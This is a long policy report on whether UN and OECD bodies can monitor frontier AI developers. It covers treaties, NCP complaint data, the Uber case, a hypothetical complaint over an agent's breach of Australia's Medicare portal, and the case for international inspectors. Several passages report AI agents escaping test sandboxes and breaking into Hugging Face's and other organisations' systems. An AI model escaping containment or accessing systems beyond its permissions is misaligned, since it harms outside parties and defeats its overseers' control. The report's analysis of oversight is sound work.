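# Can intergovernmental bodies effectively monitor private frontier AI developers?

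## What it would mean for an international body to monitor an AI company

An intergovernmental body is an organisation or office that states set up by agreement. The United Nations (UN) is the largest, and others have narrower jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states keep nuclear material out of weapons. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines for multinational companies. In the autumn of 2026 the UN's Secretary-General, its human rights chief and more than twenty political leaders asked for international oversight of frontier AI developers. These are companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as the American firms OpenAI and Anthropic.

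Monitoring an AI company means that an outside body repeatedly examines what the company does about safety and compares it with a standard. No UN body has the power to do this today. Some of the obstacles are technical, but the legal one comes first, because states make international law mainly to govern each other rather than companies.

### Why treaties bind states and not companies

A treaty binds the parties that join it. These are almost always states, and a company ordinarily cannot join. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the basic rules for treaties, requires each party to carry out its treaties in good faith. A state has no obligations under a treaty it has not accepted.

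If forty states agreed that every developer must test new models for their ability to help someone build a biological weapon, no developer would have a new duty on the day the states signed. Each state would first have to give the rule force at home, usually by passing a law, before a regulator or judge could apply it to a company. In some countries, certain treaty rules take effect without a further statute, but a national court still has to apply them. A state is responsible for its own conduct, which can include failing to regulate where it had promised to, but it is not automatically responsible for what a company on its soil does.

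The European Union is the big exception, because its members have let it make laws that apply directly to companies and fine those that break them. States have not given the UN comparable powers. The United Nations has reported that Türk, its human rights chief, supports the continuing talks on a legally binding instrument for business and human rights. But successive drafts have placed the duties on states, which would then have to regulate their companies.

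### How an international body can still reach a company

An international body can monitor a developer most directly through the host state, the state whose law governs the developer because its headquarters, staff or data centres are there. States agree on a rule, the host state writes it into law, and a national authority uses its ordinary powers to demand records, enter premises or stop a release. The international body then works with that authority or sends in its own people under the authority's protection. National law can strongly constrain companies. UN News (2025) reported that courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia had recently ruled that a company may have to answer for human rights abuses connected with its own business, its suppliers or its treatment of the environment.

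The weakness of this route is that it depends on very few host states. If the United States or China stays out of an agreement, the remaining governments cannot give an international body any power over laboratories in that country, but they can control access to their own markets. At a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a declaration on AI security, before they may sell in a market (UN News, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, allAfrica, 2026).

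A company can also consent to monitoring, and a contract can make that consent harder to withdraw. Development banks do this when they attach social and environmental conditions to a loan. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, suggested something similar for AI at the same summit. She was asked whether a developer should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to the developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and added that the switch "has to be a condition of the sale". It is unclear whether a country the size of Barbados could obtain such a term. A borrower accepts a bank's conditions because it needs the money, but a frontier developer does not obviously need anything an international body can offer. The Institute for Human Rights and Business, a think tank, raised this problem in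 its *Submission to the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, which asked what leverage exists when major AI companies decline to take part or comply, and warned that an arrangement with no answer "will lack credibility".

An international body can use publicity to put pressure on an AI company without anyone's permission. It can collect public information, add evidence from complainants and former employees, and publish a conclusion for customers, investors, staff and legislators to act on. The OECD's complaint system depends heavily on this approach. Publicity costs little, and a hostile host state cannot easily block it, but the body learns only what other people are willing and able to show it.

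In practice, one route can lead to another. A published conclusion may embarrass a host government into passing a law, and a company that expects a law may consent to monitoring before it passes, to help shape it.

### Four tests for a monitoring body

Nuclear inspectors, OECD complaint offices and UN expert panels have little in common on the surface. Four questions make it possible to compare them.

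The body's access is what it is allowed to see, which can include documents, staff, premises, the models themselves, and records of the computing power used to train them. Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. A body that can read only the framework knows what the company has promised, but not whether it kept the promise. Finding that out requires verification, which means checking the company's claim against evidence that the company does not fully control. Raw test results would help, as would rerunning the tests.

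Monitoring bodies differ in who can start an investigation. Some choose their own subjects, while others wait for a request from a member state or a complaint from a person who says a company has harmed them. This matters as much as access does, since an inspectorate with full access to a company achieves little if only the host government can ask it to inspect. An office that takes complaints from anyone may receive many of them and still have no means of checking them.

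How sound are its findings? A finding is the body's published conclusion about whether a company or state met a standard. Its worth depends on the expertise of the people who reach it, on their independence from the company and from governments, and on whether the company had a chance to reply. It also depends on candour about the evidence: "we found no breach" and "we could not tell" are different results, and a body under political pressure has reasons to blur them. Expertise will be scarce. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, described a gap in knowledge between the AI companies and the public bodies meant to keep them in check to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

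A finding sometimes leads to a remedy, meaning that the company compensates those it harmed or corrects its practice. It sometimes leads to enforcement, a consequence that someone can impose on the company or state against its will, such as a fine or a ban. Often it leads to neither, and its main use is as a document for campaigners to cite.

A monitoring body may get excellent information but have no way to act on it, or it may have a penalty that companies fear but impose it on weak evidence.

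### Monitoring and the work around it

Monitoring is one of several things international bodies do that people call "oversight". For the biological-weapons test, a standards organisation would write down how to run the test and what counts as a pass. A scientific assessment body would review the published research and report how far such tests can be trusted. A monitor would find out whether a particular company ran the test on a particular model, and what the result was. A regulator could forbid the company to release the model until the model passed.

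One institution may do more than one of these jobs, and each makes the next easier. Monitors, for example, need a standard to measure against. Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the UN's telecommunication agency, has argued that standards can turn broad commitments on AI safety into practical requirements, Stokel-Walker reported. But a standard can go unused for years, and agreeing to write one does not commit a government to letting anyone check compliance.

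### What the UN has built so far

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, created the UN's two standing bodies on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets out their mandates and limits both bodies to the non-military domain.

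The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It issues assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" in one annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may also publish shorter thematic briefs. Its membership rules protect the soundness of its findings fairly well. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees may not serve. Its funding arrangements are weaker. The UN supports the Panel from existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged outside donors, including the private sector, to contribute, provided that the contributions are public.

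The Panel meets few of the other tests because states did not design it as a monitor. It can choose the subject of a brief, but the Assembly gave it no procedure for complaints and no right to demand a company's documents, enter its offices or examine an unreleased model. Its findings carry no consequences. If a developer keeps an alarming test result to itself, the Panel will not learn of it unless somebody discloses it. The Panel can establish the general state of AI, and it has started to do so. António Guterres, the Secretary-General, presented its preliminary report on 1 July 2026 with the co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. "We can no longer say we did not know," Guterres said, according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). The Panel had warned that AI was "outpacing both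 scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*.

The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and other interested groups discuss AI, and two co-chairs write a summary. According to Stokel-Walker, the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew delegations from 163 countries and more than 3,000 participants. Guterres later noted that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI. The meeting lets more countries be heard, but it doesn't expand anyone's inspection rights. Oweke complained that technology companies had called on governments to act together on safety but "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed it. People from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft do, however, sit on a commission that the UN's telecommunication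 agency launched around the Geneva meetings.

The Assembly may revisit both mandates at its 82nd session, which opens in September 2027. Oweke pointed out that member states can bring a new resolution before then. Such resolutions can create a UN body, but they cannot oblige a state to admit that body's inspectors.

### The demands of late 2026

On 7 September, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN Human Rights Council that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity" and asked for independent checks and agreed limits (Katanich, 2026, Euronews). On 14 September, he sent an open letter to countries and AI developers, according to the Jamaica Observer's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026). By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had announced that some of their models had broken out of testing environments.

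*Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), a UN news service report carried by Global Issues, summarises the letter. Türk called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and wrote that no company should decide by itself "which risks the world must accept". Türk wanted the countries that host frontier developers to verify what the developers' systems can do, make them report serious incidents, and require human rights due diligence, which means that a company must look for the harm its business may cause and act on what it finds. Türk also urged states to work together through multilateral institutions, and the United States and China to align their approaches. National governments would hold these powers. The letter itself is an example of publicity, since a High Commissioner cannot command states or companies.

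The second demand, of 21 September, came closer to a new international body. Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, organised a joint statement, which 22 leaders from 20 countries backed at its launch, according to *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) put the figure at 21 countries and the European Commission. Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore were among the signatories. The United States and China had not signed at the launch.

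The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) asks companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, with "sufficient access" for qualified evaluators. It does not specify who would make the testing mandatory. It asks governments for common standards and shared reporting of serious incidents, and asks UN member states to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution, able to set standards, enable verification". The institution would also convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the danger changes. The word "explore" commits nobody to building this institution, but the leaders who signed the call did explicitly include verification and propose a trigger for the institution to act. They did not address how it would learn that a company had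 crossed a threshold, or what it could do if the company failed to disclose this. Others have since gone further, proposing an agency with its own inspectors.

Guterres made the third demand on 23 November, at the close of the Barbados summit, when he asked member states to "begin discussions on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". According to the UN News report, the framework should include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models", with support for countries that could not manage these alone. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he urged states to develop the framework within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place.

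A framework could mean a treaty or soft law, which is a set of agreed standards with no legal penalty for breach. In these reports, Guterres did not specify who would carry out the oversight or whether it would examine companies or the governments that supervise them. According to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026), he wanted countries to remain free to take different approaches as long as they used comparable evaluations and common terms.

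All three demands include sharing information about serious incidents, which may be the easiest place to begin. Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told Stokel-Walker that the UN should concentrate on problems that cross borders, and gave incident monitoring as an example. Oweke doubted that the events of September would change anything material at the UN in the short run. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, almost eleven months before his own deadline.

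## Complaints and published findings: the case for them and the OECD's record

Governments could take years to negotiate the framework that Guterres asked for, but they already run an international system that lets almost anyone file a complaint against a multinational company. Each of the 52 participating countries, including the United States, has a National Contact Point (NCP), a government office that hears complaints that a company has breached the OECD's guidelines. NCPs cannot punish anyone, so their record is a good guide to whether a body without legal force could change what AI developers do. States would probably agree to such a body more easily than to any other kind, because no government would have to admit inspectors and no company would have to obey a ruling.

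### Why publicity and persuasion might be enough

Frontier developers compete for a small pool of researchers, sell to companies and governments that worry about security, and raise very large sums from investors. If a respected body finds that a developer ignored a known danger, all of these groups can act on the finding. A developer that expects such a finding therefore has a reason to settle the complaint. In mediation, the two sides can agree on a new practice without first deciding whether the old one broke a rule, which suits a field with few rules so far.

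A finding can also have effects long after the case closes. In *Due Diligence and the Solo Self-Employed*, the labour lawyer van der Neut (2025) described four ways in which an NCP's conclusions could hurt a company. Publicity may damage its reputation when the case begins, when it ends, and when the NCP checks a year later what has changed. Auditors who rate companies on their social and environmental conduct may take the conclusions into account. Campaigners can use them to extract specific promises. People who sue the company can cite them in court to help define a vague legal standard, such as how much care a company owes to those it affects. Van der Neut did not claim that any of these effects had already happened.

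Buyers may have more influence than the general public. The OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) states that corporate customers increasingly consider AI risk management when deciding what to buy, although it gives no figures and was making the business case for responsible AI. Governments could go further and withhold contracts, export credits or diplomatic help from a developer that ignores a finding. Few seem to link findings to government support yet. Around half of NCPs pass their statements to trade and investment officials, according to the OECD, but its annual report for 2025, *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026), shows that only 17% inform the officials who decide whether a company is eligible for government support.

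Voluntary standards sometimes become law. The OECD has counted 21 legislative measures on human rights, labour and environmental due diligence in 11 jurisdictions, and 18 NCPs reported that they had helped develop or advised on policies that refer to OECD standards. It is hard to know how much individual complaints contributed, since legislators had many other reasons to act.

Although NCPs have no powers, some complaints to them do seem to have moved companies. In August 2024, an international union federation complained to the Dutch NCP that the confectionery maker Perfetti Van Melle was obstructing a trade union in Türkiye. According to the *Analytical Brief on Dutch NCP Cases*, the two sides reached an agreement before the NCP had offered to mediate. They might have done so anyway, but the complaint probably helped. A case against the sugar certifier Bonsucro took much longer. Three NGOs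 complained to the UK NCP in March 2019 about how Bonsucro had dealt with a Thai member company, whose operations they linked to human rights violations in Cambodia. Mediation failed, and in January 2022 the NCP found that Bonsucro had breached the guidelines when it readmitted the member. The NCP contacted both sides again in September 2024. According to the OECD, they resumed talks in January 2025, almost six years after the complaint, and later reported an agreement.

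Publicity only works if people learn the company's name. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that monitors the system, reports in its *NCP Evaluations* scorecard that only three of 51 NCPs rule out anonymity for the companies in their cases. The title of the UK NCP's *Initial assessment* (2025) of a trade union's complaint identifies the company only as "a UK bank".

### The OECD guidelines and the five steps of a complaint

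The guidelines are recommendations from governments to companies. Governments adopted them in 1976, gave NCPs the job of hearing complaints in 2000, and last revised the text in 2023. The eleven chapters cover subjects such as human rights, employment, disclosure, consumer interests and technology. Companies are supposed to carry out due diligence on all of these, including checking for harm that their suppliers or customers might cause.

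Under a legally binding OECD decision, every participating state must set up an NCP, but no company has a legal duty to follow the guidelines or to answer a complaint.

The OECD leaves the judging of complaints to the NCPs, national offices that apply an international text, and only coordinates their work. The NCPs vary in independence. Twenty of the 52 consist of one official or one team in a single ministry, while four consist of government-appointed outside experts. An NCP examining an important domestic company is therefore often part of a government that wants the company to succeed.

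A complaint can come from any person or organisation in any country, as long as the company operates in or from the country of an NCP. It then goes through five steps:

1. If the complaint involves several participating countries, their NCPs agree on which of them will lead and which will support it.
2. The lead NCP makes an initial assessment of whether the complaint deserves further examination. It considers whether the complainant is acting in good faith and has some evidence, whether the guidelines cover the matter, and whether the company has a link to it. Accepting a complaint does not mean that the company did anything wrong.
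3. The NCP offers its "good offices", which usually means mediation between the two sides.
4. The NCP publishes a final statement. It can recommend changes whether or not the sides have agreed. Some NCPs also issue a determination, a statement that the company did or did not observe the guidelines.
5. The NCP follows up, normally about a year later, to see whether the company has done what it agreed to do or what the NCP recommended.

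### What an NCP can make a company disclose

An NCP can ask a company for anything, but it cannot force the company to hand over a document, open its premises or let staff answer questions. Van der Neut pointed out that it also cannot award damages or order anyone into mediation. The complaint offices of development banks have similar limits, although the bank has a loan to bargain with.

A company can cooperate with an NCP and still withhold information from the complainants. In March 2020, four federations of Indigenous peoples in Peru and four NGOs complained to the Dutch NCP about Pluspetrol, an oil company registered in Amsterdam. The company turned down mediation. It wrote to the NCP and sent it information, but generally refused to let the complainants see what it had sent, according to the *Analytical Brief on Dutch NCP Cases*. The NCP proceeded without the company's consent and concluded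 that Pluspetrol had failed to disclose basic facts about its structure, operations and ownership. It also drew on UN Development Programme data to find that the clean-up of the oil sites was incomplete.

The NCP could reach these conclusions because it did not need evidence from the company. Anyone could see that the public information was missing, and a UN agency had data on the pollution. An NCP could similarly establish that an AI developer had never published the test results it promised. It would find it much harder to establish what an unreleased model did in an internal test, since nobody outside the company would have observed it. UN human rights experts who write to companies with questions face the same problem.

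An NCP can count a company's silence against it, which gives the company some reason to answer. The Dutch NCP, for example, held that Pluspetrol had failed to demonstrate, publicly or to the NCP, that it was acting in the spirit of the law on tax. This approach works best when the information would reflect well on the company. A developer with an alarming test result might reasonably prefer to be criticized for poor disclosure than to publish the result.

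### What happened to complaints in 2025

NCPs received 120 complaints in 2025, more than twice the previous record of 58. Many of these were still open at the end of the year, so outcomes have to be judged from the 56 complaints that NCPs closed in 2025, regardless of when they received them.

| Complaints closed in 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| All closed complaints | 56 |
| Not accepted | 26 |
| Accepted and concluded | 30 |
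| Accepted complaints that went to mediation | 12 |
| Accepted complaints that ended in agreement | 7 |
| Accepted complaints that ended without agreement | 23 |
| Determinations, all of them against the company | 7 |

The OECD published some of these figures only as percentages. It reported the 12 mediations as 40% of accepted complaints, and it stated that seven determinations made up 30% of the cases where the parties failed to agree, which gives 23 such cases.

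Only three of the 12 mediated complaints (25%) ended in agreement, so roughly four of the seven agreements must have come about in some other way, perhaps through direct talks like those Perfetti Van Melle held. The success rate of mediation has fallen quickly, from 73% in 2023 and 57% in 2024. One possible reason is that NCPs are persuading more of the reluctant companies to take part. The company's refusal to mediate explained 64% of the cases without agreement in 2023, compared with 39% in 2025. A company that takes part unwillingly may be less likely to settle. With only a dozen mediations in a year, though, the rate could also vary by chance.

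NCPs made recommendations in 96% of the cases where the two sides failed to agree. They were more hesitant to say whether the company had breached the guidelines, and only seven NCPs have issued a determination in any case closed in the last three years. All seven determinations in 2025 went against the company, but NCPs tend to issue one when a company has refused to engage or talks have broken down, and they do sometimes clear companies. In a case about cobalt from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the Dutch NCP concluded that the carmaker Stellantis had met the disclosure standards that applied when the complaint arrived.

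A concluded case took 883 days on average, or about 29 months, while the OECD's target is 12 to 14 months. The average was even longer in 2024, at 1,067 days, and two cases that NCPs concluded in 2025 had lasted more than five and a half years.

NCPs often lose track of what a company does after a case ends, so they mostly do not know whether companies follow their recommendations. They had planned to follow up on 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but in 2025 they reported follow-up on recommendations in only six. In two of the six, the company had carried out all the recommendations, and in two it had carried out none. In the other two, the NCP repeated what each side told it and drew no conclusion. Six cases are far too few to estimate a compliance rate.

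The National Contact Points (NCPs) have very few staff to look into complaints. In 2025, all 52 NCPs together had the equivalent of 93 full-time employees. The largest had seven, the smallest had a tenth of one, and 38% had one or fewer. A quarter of the staff were new to the job. When NCPs review each other's work, they often recommend more resources, which is among the advice that governments find hardest to follow.

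The workload is growing too. Individuals made 71% of the new complaints, up from 23% a year earlier, and NCPs usually turn down individuals' complaints at the first stage. Among the complaints closed in 2025, NCPs accepted 39% of those from individuals, 63% of those from trade unions and 86% of those from NGOs. Some NCPs have asked for training in handling AI-generated complaints.

The OECD treats the record number of complaints as a sign that more people know about the system. OECD Watch, which looks mainly at what complainants got out of it, is less satisfied. Its *State of Remedy 2025* (2026), which covers only complaints by communities and NGOs, reports that many complaints have contributed to remedy and better business practice, but that some NCPs perform much worse than others. OECD Watch argues that the voluntary nature of the standards must change first, and wants governments to regulate.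 Its earlier *Analysing community and NGO-led complaints concluded in 2024* counted just three agreements, plus one that the parties reached outside the process, even though NCPs had accepted the great majority of the complaints.

The OECD's figures support much of this criticism. They also suggest that a well-prepared NGO can usually have its complaint heard, which a person harmed by an AI system cannot expect from any UN body today.

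### The Uber and Shein cases

Among the cases the OECD describes for 2025, the system came closest to judging a company's use of AI in a complaint about Uber. The International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers (IAATW), a federation of more than twenty drivers' organisations, filed it with the Dutch NCP on 6 April 2021, after eight months of recording testimony from members. The complaint alleged that Uber had not done enough to look into the risks to its drivers' safety, pay and hours, and did not communicate properly with drivers or their representatives. It also objected to deactivation, in which Uber locks a driver out of the app.

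The complaint concerned Costa Rica, India, Nigeria, Panama, South Africa, the United Kingdom and Uruguay. Uber is an American company, but its Dutch subsidiary, Uber B.V., signs the contracts with drivers in several of these countries, and Uber had chosen the Netherlands as the place to arbitrate disputes about those contracts. The NCPs of Costa Rica, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore agreed that the Dutch NCP should lead, according to the OECD's record of the case.

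The NCP accepted the complaint in 2022. Both sides accepted its offer of good offices, but they could not agree on the terms of reference, and mediation never began. IAATW's *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025) gives a harsher account. IAATW's president, Biju Mathew, said that Uber had refused to take part and had instead signed secret contracts with other unions.

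The NCP then examined the complaint itself and published its final statement on 21 May 2025, more than four years after the filing. It found that Uber had fallen short in three respects:

- Uber had not carried out proper due diligence on drivers' earnings, and there was a significant risk that drivers earned less than a living wage.
- Its deactivation practices did not meet the standards for transparency, non-discrimination and a fair way to complain. The NCP was particularly concerned about decisions by algorithm and about allegations of racial bias.
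- It informed drivers through the app and similar channels, but did not involve them or their representatives enough in decisions about their work.

The NCP recommended that Uber make a plan, with milestones and deadlines, for reaching a living wage. It also recommended that Uber explain its deactivation rules, give drivers an effective way to appeal, and talk regularly to independent unions. The NCP planned to check on progress a year later.

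Courts in many countries have spent years considering whether Uber's drivers are employees. The NCP did not have to decide this, because the guidelines expect due diligence either way. This flexibility would be useful for AI. The law on who is liable for an agent's actions is still unsettled, but an NCP could examine whether a developer took sensible precautions without waiting for the courts.

A regulator that could impose fines was examining the same practice at about the same time. In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). CNIL, the French data regulator, had received a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in 2020 and worked on it with the Dutch authority. The Dutch authority found that Uber had suspended accounts for suspected fraud, and suspended or closed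 them for low customer ratings, without any human involvement. European law restricts such decisions when they seriously affect a person. DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) reported that Uber called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. Uber also said that its current policies included human review and let drivers contest suspensions.

The NCP had concluded that Uber's procedures were opaque and that using AI in them was risky. The data authority, which could investigate under European law, established how Uber actually made the decisions. A company can dispute a judgement about its procedures much more easily than a finding that no human was involved. The authority also imposed the second-largest fine ever under European privacy law, while the NCP could only give advice. It is unclear whether the NCP influenced Uber's current policies,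 because regulators were pressing the company on the same point.

The binding route was no quicker, however. This fine came about six years after the complaint, although the same complaint had led to fines of €10 million and €290 million earlier. The binding route also protected drivers under European law, whereas the NCP examined Uber's treatment of drivers in seven countries outside the EU, including Panama and Nigeria, and published a finding that European regulators had no authority to make.

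IAATW also tried to turn the finding into law, which is how supporters of soft law hope findings will be used. Governments, unions and employers were due to discuss a binding treaty on platform work at the International Labour Organization's annual conference two weeks after the NCP published its statement, and IAATW urged them to build on the NCP's recommendations.

The complaint against Shein, the Chinese-Singaporean fashion retailer, shows that the system can cover a company from a country that has not joined it. In June 2023, two French members of parliament complained to the French NCP about working conditions, consumer protection and environmental harm. Shein took part in mediation, which failed. In September 2025, the NCP found that the company had not observed several provisions of the guidelines. It also noted that Shein had made efforts to formalise a sustainability policy since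 the complaint. Shein disputed the analysis. China has no NCP, but the French NCP could take the complaint because Shein operates in France. The same reasoning would apply to a Chinese AI developer that does business there.

### What the OECD expects of AI developers

In February 2026, the OECD published guidance on due diligence for AI. It lists six steps that companies should take: build responsible conduct into their policies and management, identify possible harms, stop or reduce them, track the results, communicate what they have done, and help to provide a remedy where appropriate. For a developer whose agents use live websites, this could mean looking for ways an agent might enter a system without permission, restricting its access, and recording whether the restrictions hold. If the restrictions fail, it could mean telling the people affected and helping to repair the damage. The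 guidance includes examples of response plans that a company prepares before it deploys a system, and of when to suspend a system.

The guidance applies to developers, to those who supply them with data, chips, cloud computing or money, and to those who use AI, such as banks and hospitals. A complainant who expects a developer to ignore an NCP could therefore complain about the developer's investors or cloud provider, who may care more about their standing with the OECD.

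Like the guidelines, the guidance is voluntary. The OECD explained that its examples "are not meant to represent an exhaustive check list" and that some will not suit every situation. This flexibility is sensible for a text that covers so many kinds of company, but it lets a developer argue that any particular precaution was unnecessary. OECD Watch said in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that it was disappointed that the text does not set out the many ways in which AI can harm people and the environment, or address its misuse by repressive governments. It still advised campaigners to cite the guidance in complaints.

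They have had little time to do so. The OECD's report on 2025 describes no complaint against a frontier AI developer. It records 13 new complaints in the information and communication sector, which includes AI companies. The sector's share of new complaints was nearly double its historical average. The OECD says the role of NCPs in AI cases "may continue to evolve".

The OECD also runs a reporting scheme for developers. It grew out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 group of large democracies began in 2023 and which produced a voluntary code of conduct for companies that build advanced AI. Since February 2025, companies have been able to answer a standard questionnaire about how they apply the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to take part. The questions cover topics such as how a company identifies risks, secures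 its systems and handles incidents. Companies choose whether to report and how much detail to give, and the OECD does not check the answers against their internal records. The answers make it easier to compare what developers say about themselves, and a complainant could quote them against a company that had behaved differently.

### How a complaint about the Medicare breach would go

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Suppose that an Australian patients' group files a complaint with the Australian NCP on 1 January 2027, arguing that OpenAI did too little to prevent the breach and should have made sure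 the government heard about it sooner.

The Australian and American NCPs would first have to decide who leads. Under the guidelines, as the UK NCP has explained, a complaint goes to the NCP of the country where the issue arose, which here is Australia. In practice, the NCP of the company's home country often takes over. In 2025, 15 cases closed in which the harm occurred in one participating country and the company had its headquarters in another, and the home country's NCP led about two-thirds of them. The OECD says this is because complainants and NCPs often want to change policy at headquarters. Australia would have the better claim here, because the portal and the officials who dealt with the breach are there. It also has one of the better-staffed NCPs, with more than three full-time employees. If the patients' group widened its complaint to how OpenAI tests agents everywhere, the American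 NCP would have a stronger case for leading. If it led, a US government office would be judging one of the country's most important companies.

The complaint should pass the initial assessment fairly easily. NCPs accept most complaints from NGOs, and this one would concern an incident that the Australian prime minister had already condemned. The group could also cite the new guidance as a standard, since AusNCP's *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) recommends it to companies as the most comprehensive available on managing AI risks.

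OpenAI could decline mediation without legal consequences. It might accept, because the direct harm was small and a promise to report future breaches within a few days would require little of it. The two sides would still have to agree on terms, the step at which the Uber mediation failed. They would probably argue over whether the patients' group could see the agent's logs and whether it could talk about them afterwards.

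If mediation failed, the NCP would examine the complaint using whatever evidence it could get. It would have an advantage over most investigators of AI companies in this case because the victim holds part of the record. The portal's own logs might show what the agent did there, and Australian officials know when they were notified and what they were told. The NCP could find from this evidence that the notice came too late, but it could not establish when OpenAI's staff first learned of the breach unless the company told it. That date matters because knowing in June and waiting to report the breach would be a problem of honesty, which is much more serious than the monitoring problem of not discovering it until September. The NCP also could not independently find out whether the agent had entered other systems whose owners never noticed.

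The final statement would probably recommend faster notification and tighter limits on what agents can access. It might include a determination that OpenAI had not observed the guidelines, but it could not require the company to pay anyone.

On the OECD's target timetable, the case would end by March 2028. At the 2025 average of 883 days, it would end in early June 2029, and the NCP would follow up on its recommendations in mid-2030. OpenAI will almost certainly have replaced the agent several times by then. Advice about that agent would be useless, so the NCP would do better to focus on how quickly the company must report a breach, whichever model causes it.

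## The case for international inspectors inside AI companies

An inspector with the right to read OpenAI's records and question its staff could probably determine when the company first learned of the breach in the Medicare example, which an NCP could not. Some people want an international agency to have that right. Their usual model is the IAEA, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites.

In 2023, academics, companies, the Pope and the UN Secretary-General all raised the possibility of an "IAEA for AI". The Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield wrote that none of them had a substantive plan, and he proposed one in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on binding limits on AI by the end of 2026 and to have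 an independent body enforce them (The Next Web, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

### Why supporters think a neutral body must look for itself

The argument for international inspectors starts from the fact that AI risks cross borders. An agent built on a model trained in California can do damage in any country with an internet connection. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* described a threat that no member of the Council "can contain alone". Australia, for example, has no authority over a laboratory in San Francisco, so it can only ask the company or the American government what happened. An international inspectorate would give exposed countries some share in the oversight. But cross-border risk shows only that governments need to cooperate, and they could do that without inspectors by exchanging incident reports.

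Supporters also argue that companies cannot be trusted to report on themselves. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability late in testing has already paid for the model, and its competitors may be about to release theirs, so it has good reasons to delay the bad news or play it down. Bengio told the Council that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but have no convincing technical solutions. The companies say they would slow down if they could. Bengio thinks they can, but he warned governments not to count on it. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their initial calls to "pace the frontier".

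The companies' record on disclosure is better than this suggests, though, because they do sometimes publish embarrassing facts. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also confirmed that its agents had played a part in an earlier incident in May, and Anthropic reported four cases in which its own models had reached other organisations' systems, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. But Hugging Face, like Australia in the Medicare case, had its own evidence because it was the victim. It counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. Outsiders have no such evidence when something goes wrong entirely inside a developer.

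A national regulator could solve that problem by inspecting the companies in its own country, but supporters of an international agency argue that rival states will not trust each other's inspections. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe an American regulator's assurance that American laboratories were following the rules, and American officials would be just as doubtful of a Chinese one. Each government might then let its own developers cut corners for fear that the other was already doing so. Inspectors who answered to neither government could reassure both if both let them in.

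The history of arms control supports only part of this. The Soviet Union objected to on-site inspections for much of the Cold War. When the superpowers reached agreements in the early 1970s, each checked on the other with satellites, seismographs and spies, as Belfield notes, and no neutral body was involved. Rivals can therefore sometimes verify an agreement on their own. This would be harder with AI, because a satellite can find a large data centre but cannot show which model a company is training there or how the model did in safety tests.

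### What Altman, Amodei and Bengio asked the Security Council for

France convened the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026 for its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Charbel Raphael wrote in *Charbel Raphael's Shortform* that France wanted governments to treat frontier AI as they had treated nuclear technology after 1945, with independent evaluation of models, oversight and legal liability. Even so, none of the three best-known speakers asked for international inspectors, and they differed in how much outside checking they wanted.

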